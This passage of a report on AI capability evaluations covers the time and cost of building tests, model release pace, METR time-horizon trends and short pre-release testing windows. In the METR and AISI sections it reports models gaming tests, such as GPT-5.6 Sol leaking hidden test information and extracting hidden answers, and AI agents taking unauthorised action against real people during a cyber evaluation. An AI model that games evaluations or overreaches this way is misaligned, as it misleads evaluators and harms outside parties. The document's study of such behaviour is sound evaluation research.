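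Realistic tests can be expensive too. EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber test in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers. For a suite the size of Cybench, the flaws alone would cost $2 million to $4 million. The suite could also lose tasks at any time, since a flaw stops being secret when someone else reports it.

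One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. Finding one would demonstrate the ability, but if the model found nothing, evaluators couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or had looked at software without a serious flaw. To rule out the ability, they need targets they know can be broken into.

### The repair of SWE-bench

SWE-bench also used existing material, drawing its 2,294 tasks from real problems in software projects on GitHub. Evaluators often used it as a rough measure of whether models could speed up AI research. After its release in October 2023, many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve or to lack necessary information. Apollo points out that these flaws made results on the original version misleading.

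OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version of SWE-bench, in August 2024, ten months after the original. It had hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the problems by hand, and it kept 500. Ten months is a reasonable estimate of how much longer the original needed before its scores could support a serious decision. Reviewers can easily divide the problems among themselves, so having more of them at the start could have removed much of this delay.

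The developers also estimated how long each problem would take an engineer, which is much less work than timing one doing it. Kwa and colleagues used those estimates to calculate time horizons, which doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low for the easier problems. A team that relied on the 70-day figure would have thought it had about half as much time to build its next test as the 143-day figure implies.

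### A laboratory trial

Human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to AI with people who don't, take the longest. The largest in biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

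One of the organisers, writing for METR, says that the project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. They began by August 2024 if that year ended with the laboratory work, or by February 2025 if it included the analysis. Before the first session, they had to design and pilot the tasks and recruit the participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that an ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the study.

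More staff could not have shortened the sessions much. Participants had to grow human cells through three rounds, among other tasks, and cells take days to multiply. Participants were also supposed to learn by trial and error, which takes time however many people supervise them. The laboratory had to run separate morning and afternoon groups to fit everyone in, but a bigger laboratory would only have let more people take part at once.

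The pilots didn't reveal how hard the tasks were. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the second day, the organisers had to relax the standard for moving on from the first exercise because few people were meeting it. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or a longer trial next time, and either would add to the development time.

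Participants in the AI group started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, then received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the study ended. The results therefore come from a mixture of models, most of which already had successors when the paper came out.

Repeating the study should be faster. According to METR's account, the team now knows how to run such a study, most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward. METR recommends a trial every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still accurate. But some threats need new study designs. To test whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons, organisers would have to recruit whole teams of experts and define success in research that nobody has done before.

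*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks and reused existing tests, including the one from SecureBio. Ten people without a science background worked on written questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background typically did one longer task each. This kind of study is much easier to organise than one in a laboratory, but it doesn't test laboratory skill.

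### Which delays more staff could shorten

Most of the time in these records went into finding people, building infrastructure and correcting mistakes, and less went into waiting that nobody could have shortened. The longest task for which METR has a measured human time takes 18.5 hours, so one attempt fits into three working days, and the length of the tasks can't account for the several researcher-years METR spent. That time went into the many attempts, the failures and the checking, and METR could have divided much of this work among more people. Even in the laboratory trial, which took more than a year, the sessions took up only eight weeks.

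Staffing is currently the more common limit, though this will change once baselines take weeks. The shortage is mainly of particular skills. MirrorCode lacked experienced engineers, and the Virology Capabilities Test depended on specialists who had to be persuaded to take part. METR said in its account of the trial that talent, especially people who are excellent at running operations, was a bigger obstacle than money.

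Adding staff helps less when a team doesn't yet know how hard its tasks are. MirrorCode's tasks were too easy, and the trial's were too hard. Both teams could have learned this sooner from earlier and larger pilots, but they would still have had to wait for the results before fixing their designs.

The table gathers the dates and costs. "Inferred" marks dates that come from indirect evidence.

| Test | Start | Finish | People and hours | Cost | What took the time |
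|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, first version | Unknown | March 2025 | Over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours; several researcher-years on baselines | Tens to low hundreds of thousands of dollars for HCAST baselines | Creating tasks, recruiting professionals, failed attempts |
| METR's suite, enlarged | After March 2025 (inferred) | January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Quality checks, repairs to old tasks, new software |
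| MirrorCode | Unknown | June 2026; preliminary results in April | 3 authors and 5 other contributors; one main engineer | Grant from METR, amount unknown | Infrastructure, adding programs, preventing cheating |
| Virology Capabilities Test | By June 2024 (inferred) | April 2025 | 68 experts | About $0.4 million (estimate) | Recruiting virologists, peer review |
| Cybench | Unknown; newest puzzles from March 2024 | August 2024 | 27 authors | Unknown | Getting old puzzles to run, writing solutions and smaller questions |
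| SWE-bench Verified | After October 2023 (inferred) | August 2024 | 93 developers | Unknown | Checking problems by hand |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | By August 2024 or February 2025 (inferred) | February 2026 | 4 staff for over a year; 153 participants for up to 156 hours each | $1.9 million | Design, approvals, recruitment, eight weeks of sessions, analysis |

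## How often new frontier models arrive and how fast capability grows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 24 models from August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did. That is about one every 20 days. SWE-bench Verified came out ten months after the original SWE-bench, long enough for the three companies to release about 15 models at this pace.

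The table lists these 24. METR's dated log of its time-horizon results is a rough guide to when models came out, because METR usually posts a result days or weeks after the release.

| METR posted a result | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 30 September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | | |
| 19 December 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
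| 3 February 2026 | | | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | | |
| 20 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| 10 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | | |
| 15 April 2026 | | | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 May 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | |
| No result by 8 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | |
| Later models, to November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon |

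Up to May 2026, the median gap between METR's postings was 63 days for OpenAI's models, 70 days for Anthropic's, and 23 days for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined. Google's models had only two postings, 71 days apart. These medians only approximate the time between releases. For example, METR's postings for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 63 days apart, but Anthropic released the models about two and a half months apart.

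Over the whole period, OpenAI released a model about every eight weeks on average, Anthropic about every six and a half weeks, and Google about every four months. These averages don't depend on the exact dates of releases between the first and the last. METR skips some releases, so the true gaps are probably shorter.

METR needs one to two weeks to run its suite on a model. If it had tested all 24 models one after another, the work would have taken 24 to 48 of the 66 weeks. One team could do that but would have little time left to build the next suite.

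### What counts as a new model

Many of these releases are updates to a model that evaluators have already tested. Only five are new generations: GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4. At least six set a record on METR's scale between August 2025 and May 2026.

| What to count | Models | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named model | 24 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 20 days |
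| New generations | 5 | August 2025 to November 2026 | Just under 4 months |
| Records on METR's scale | At least 6 | August 2025 to May 2026 | At most 55 days |

The gap between releases is about six times longer if only models that set a new capability record are counted. Evaluators who run existing tests have to plan for a release about every 20 days, because any release might need at least a quick check. The gap between records matters more for those who build tests, because a model weaker than the current best one doesn't bring a test suite any closer to its ceiling.

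Records are hard to identify. GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 set successive records on METR's original suite, with estimated time horizons of 138, 173 and 289 minutes. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 fell short of GPT-5. But the 95% intervals for GPT-5 (68 to 281 minutes) and Codex-Max (81 to 411 minutes) overlap too much to be sure that Codex-Max was better. GPT-5.2 set a fourth record, with about 6.6 hours on the revised suite, and Opus 4.6 set a fifth later the same month. Mythos Preview presumably set the sixth, since METR posted its result with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

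Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where no other model in the comparison scored above 87.8%. In the same announcement, Astra scores 61.2 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scores 65.7.

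Releases were much rarer a few years ago. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 almost three years later, in March 2023, with GPT-3.5 in between. A team that needed ten months to build an evaluation and started when GPT-3 came out could have finished two years before GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after only about 13 months, so a team that started the same work when GPT-5 came out would have finished about three months before GPT-6 Astra. The 13-month figure is approximate because OpenAI gave no date in the GPT-6 Astra announcement, but it described June to August 2026 as the previous three months.

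Each generation now seems to bring a somewhat smaller improvement than before, but in much less time. METR's time-horizon estimates rise from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4, or roughly five doublings in 34 months. They rise from 3.6 hours for GPT-5, on METR's revised suite, to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, or three and a half doublings in 13 months. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the suite.

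### Small updates, large updates and unreleased models

A model's version number is a poor guide to how much new testing it needs. GPT-6 Astra was a new generation, but it scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, against 59.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gained about five percentage points on GeneBench Pro. The difference was much larger in hacking. OpenAI built a test from software flaws found between June and August 2026, so that neither model could have learned about them in training, and Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88% of tasks at the first attempt and Sol 56%.

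An evaluator with a fixed amount of time should therefore have spent most of it on Astra's hacking ability. The small gains on the two biology tests suggest that earlier biology results were less out of date than earlier hacking results. They don't justify skipping weapons tests, because neither biology test measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

A minor version can also bring a big change. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with 21.4% for Fable 5. Both versions scored 87.8% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so an evaluator who looked only at mathematics might have concluded that the update was too small to need testing. Evaluators have to run at least a few tests in each area of risk to find out whether an update is minor.

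The release date is often unclear. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying users over the following days. At launch, the model refused advanced security work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, but OpenAI planned to loosen those safeguards within weeks for users of a programme called Daybreak. Astra's usefulness to an attacker might therefore change well after launch, even without a new model.

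Some dangers also begin before release. A model that can automate AI research matters most inside the company that made it, where staff can use it as soon as it works. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. If they are even partly right, a test finished on launch day comes too late to warn about this risk. The relevant interval is the time between internal versions, whose dates companies seldom publish.

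### Why METR's doubling time fell

The speed of improvement is a better guide than release dates to how long a test will stay useful. METR's published doubling times fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 4.3 months in January 2026 and, according to Faisal's report on the latest update, to about 3.6 months in November 2026. The three estimates used different methods, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that progress is steadily accelerating.

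METR's January results make it possible to separate the changes. METR calculated doubling times on its old suite of 170 tasks and its new one of 228, for three starting dates:

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The March 2025 headline estimate covered the period since 2019, while the January 2026 headline estimate of 131 days covered only the period since 2023. Changing the period lowers the estimate from 196 days to 165, and the new suite lowers it by another 34 days, to 131. The top row hardly changes because METR reused the old results for its oldest models instead of retesting them.

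The new suite gives a faster trend because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so an equally reasonable selection could have given a different trend. The 95% intervals for the two estimates of the trend since 2023 overlap substantially, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

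November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, nearly matches the old suite's figure for models since 2024, so it is weak evidence of any further acceleration during 2026. The latest suite, from Kinniment and colleagues, also can't be compared directly with either earlier suite, because its tasks are much longer and their human times are mostly estimated.

Others had noticed the faster pace before METR changed its headline figure. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put it at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, which is tenfold growth a year. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies had made fast gains by scaling up reinforcement learning (training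 by trial and error) and could not keep expanding it at that rate. So far, the November figure does not support that forecast.

Estimates for individual models have been unstable. In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and 63 minutes for 80%. The ratio between the two was about 14, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six for earlier models. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% figure lay on the existing trend, which suggests that noise had inflated the 50% figure. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and two days later Cotra gave the horizon as about 12 hours. *Understanding AI* concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

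The trend over several years is more reliable, because an error in one model's estimate has less effect on it. ErnestScribbler made another correction by counting the attempts that people failed as well as those they completed. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional and make progress on them look slower than it was.

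The 3.6-month and 4.3-month figures are not precise enough to justify choosing between them when planning a test, but a team that still relied on the original seven-month figure would set the test's ceiling much too low.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

A constant doubling time is useful for forecasting only if a doubling means much the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data. METR's usual method assumes that a model's odds of success fall along a straight line as tasks double in length:

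log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs for the task, a the model's ability and b how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. Fithian and Nguyen replaced log2(t) with a flexible curve, f(log2(t)), and estimated its shape from the data. The curve can rise steeply where longer tasks are much harder for AI and flatten where they aren't.

The resulting curve was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a doubling means little, and close to a straight line elsewhere. To check that they weren't fitting noise, the statisticians divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried, mostly because it did better on models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

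Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's trend therefore seems to measure ability on these tasks well, even where its figures in hours are misleading.

Long tasks pose the more serious problem for anyone building a new suite. The longest tasks in METR's public data take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line after that. If difficulty stays flat between 40 and 160 hours, one new model could use up what appeared to be two doublings of headroom. If it rises steeply, the suite will last longer than the doubling time implies.

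Cotra suggests that an AI agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting them up and keeping good records. An hour of debugging a single fault is hard to share out, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs that several people could do at once. Cotra doubts that dividing the work would succeed completely, since people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

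METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, which should help keep its long tasks hard. But the longer a task is, the harder it is to find one that doesn't split. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of one person. On that scale, a project that would take one person a month but a large team a week would count as a one-week task.

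Fithian and Nguyen also found that repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would. If runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but in METR's data this happened 83% of the time. Evaluators who want a more precise horizon estimate therefore gain more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones, and creating new tasks is the slow part of building a suite.

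### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* offers a check on METR's trend that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. It combines many tests into a single scale by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different tests. But a gain of 10 points on this scale doesn't correspond to any number of hours or any particular skill.

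Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at the time, with 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. A five-point gain should take a little over four months at 14 points a year, but Fable 5.2 came only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A single gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

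Stronger evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unpublished data, including the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Cotra's summary, capability at Anthropic grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. AI doing research was probably the main reason it was still growing at that rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

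Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw. METR's public doubling times don't show a twofold speed-up over the same period. The two findings could still be consistent, since the assessment covers one company and its internal models, while the public trend follows the best released model from any company.

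Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, because progress on methods rises only with the square root of labour productivity. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, since the easiest improvements get used up sooner.

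This model is simple, its inputs are uncertain, and the staff estimates that agree with it are informal. But it matters for anyone planning a test, because the usual calculation of a suite's useful life assumes a constant doubling time. If AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, the doubling time will shrink while the team builds the test. If a team expects a doubling time of 3.6 months and it turns out to be 1.8 months, the test's headroom will last half as long as expected.

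Some critics think these trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in these data were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the chart.

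In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The gap between models' performance on test tasks and on ordinary work matters a great deal for estimating danger, because real attacks are usually messier than test tasks. It does less to keep a test useful for longer. How long a suite of well-specified, automatically scored tasks remains useful depends on how fast models improve on such tasks, even if they improve slowly at ordinary work. Builders could use messier tasks that models would take longer to master, but people would then have to judge the answers, which takes longer than running a program.

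## How long testing takes and when the results appear

METR's time-horizon suite could in theory run in a day, but with the staff work involved, the process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Inside METR's one to two weeks

METR staff start by setting up access to the model. If it isn't public yet, they arrange access controls and debug the API through which METR's software sends it requests. If it's open-source, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, because the tasks are private.

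Staff next do elicitation on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, which may be ReAct (a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result) or a full coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. They also fix failures that come from the setup rather than the model. The practice tasks are separate from the main set, so the setup isn't tuned to the tasks that are scored.

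METR then launches six runs of each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. A run continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Staff restart broken runs, repair faulty tasks, and check whether the model had enough tokens, since a run may fail only because the limit was too low.

Finally, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers go through the flagged runs and correct the scores before METR calculates the time horizon.

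This review can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with ReAct. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

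| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so this measurement never finished if run time ends only when the evaluator has a result it stands behind. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

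Other evaluators have the same problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Software can do some of the review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. But this works only if the developer lets evaluators see the reasoning.

Newer tests may need even more staff time per model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers scored themselves. People have to read every design that each new model produces, whereas a program can check a thousand coding tasks overnight.

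Securing the tests also takes work. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In October it described changes it had made to secure its tests and said some work remained.

### How long the public waits

The table compares release dates with the dates on which METR logged a time horizon for each model.

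| Model | Release | METR logged a result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

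The median delay is about a month. GPT-5 has none because METR started early. OpenAI gave METR a first version on 10 July 2025, and METR had preliminary results by 1 August, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The evaluation still took three weeks, but it was over before the public could use the model. (METR only launched the page with its log in February 2026, so the earlier dates may be off by a day or so.)

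The delays for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are probably unusual. METR switched to its enlarged suite on 29 January 2026 and logged both models within a week, so it may have waited for the new tasks before logging them. It also logged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and again on 3 February, so a log entry is not always METR's first measurement of a model. The other three models that came out before their results had delays of 15 to 36 days, not much longer than the suite takes to run.

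A month's delay has little effect on METR's estimate of the trend, because the best time horizon grows by about 17% in a month if it doubles every 131 days. The delay matters much more to anyone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because customers are already using the model when the result appears. A late result can also describe a model that is no longer the best. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a longer horizon than GPT-5.2, the day after METR logged GPT-5.2.

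Some models never get a result. In early September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 as recent models without time horizons, although GPT-5.5 had come out in April. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI. It occasionally tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

The log also omits some models METR has tested. METR adds a model only when the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing even though METR ran the suite on it. A very capable model may therefore be absent because METR tested it but could not measure it reliably.

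Several of METR's recent assessments don't produce a time horizon. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved, and METR couldn't establish the limit. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

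For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. METR added a few tests of its own, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It published its summary on 1 September, in time for Anthropic's system card, the developer's report on a new model. This approach avoids the delay, but the conclusions depend more on the developer's figures. Anthropic could also edit the text before METR approved it.

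### How much time testers get

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single API connection with other testers, so they quickly reach its request limit and can't finish large evaluations before the launch.

Dates in system cards and testers' reports give a more mixed picture. The table uses testing periods that miclchen collected, plus METR's own figure for Mythos 5.1. Miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research and only spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also omits models with no disclosed testing period.

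| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
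| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The time testers get with models has not steadily declined. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, which fits what testers told Axios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had about a week with each Opus model.

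OpenAI's early models had much longer periods of outside testing. The company began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the launch, and outside testers worked with versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table because they cover open-ended probing by many experts at different stages of training, whereas most of the later figures describe one organisation's evaluation.

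Testers can have even less time than their access dates suggest. Apollo Research received versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February, but Apollo indicated that its real testing window was shorter. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

### Why a small compute budget gives low scores

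Evaluators short of time or API capacity can limit how many tokens the model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that such limits can make a model look much less capable than it is (reported by MLex in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 3 July 2026).

AISI gave models different token budgets for the same hacking tasks and calculated their time horizon at an 80% success rate at each budget. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. That difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. A government that saw only the low-budget result might think it had a year longer to prepare than it did.

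A fixed token limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to how long the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task can take billions. The hardest tasks are also the ones that would show whether a model had become dangerous. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million.

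The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time was 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, though this conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

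These results don't apply equally to every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within their usual token budgets. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, noted that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

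Larger token budgets don't have to cost much. In that earlier study, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 78 hacking tasks, the number in AISI's analysis of token use, would cost about $3,900.

Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose the tester's connection allows two million tokens a minute. If all 390 runs use their full 50 million tokens, the test takes almost seven days. If each run is limited to 2.5 million tokens, it takes about eight hours. A tester with three days can finish only the smaller test. If two testers share the connection equally, the larger test takes nearly two weeks.

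Even an unlimited connection isn't enough for very long tasks, because the steps in each run must happen one after another. The 19-day run in Epoch AI's MirrorCode would have outlasted most of the testing periods in the table. An evaluator can run a hundred such tasks at once but can't finish any of them in a week. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It has also released a tool, optstop, that ends testing where estimates are already precise and continues where they are uncertain. Such savings leave more of a limited allowance for the hardest tasks.

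### What the rules require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most kinds of systemic risk and most testing methods, according to miclchen. Testers usually get less time than that. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, also says that assessing substantially new systems often takes at least 20 business days.

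No testing period in the table reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, as METR received it four weeks before the release and worked on it for three. METR had half the recommended time with Mythos 5.1, and AISI had less than a sixth with Opus 4.6. The comparison doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the code, because the wording allows exceptions, most of the releases came from a series of similar models, and outside testing is only part of what developers do. But 20 business days is a reasonable target, because it would let METR finish its usual one to two weeks of work and follow up on surprising results.

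Company policies can require regular assessments without giving testers a set amount of time. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. As hugobowne explains in *Section 2*, this version puts less weight on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must also discuss how the model affects the previous report.

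These reports can reflect new evidence between major releases. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing its August 2026 Risk Report and recent incidents in cyber evaluations. But outside testers can't learn from a reporting schedule how many days or tokens they will have with the next model.

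### Which delays developers could remove

Developers could have prevented much of the 15-day wait for METR's result on Opus 4.6 by giving METR the model earlier. Running the suite takes one to two weeks, so with access two or three weeks before launch, METR could probably have published on launch day. The same applies to the 25-day wait for Opus 4.5. The results would have arrived in time to affect the releases, though the testing would have taken the same amount of work.

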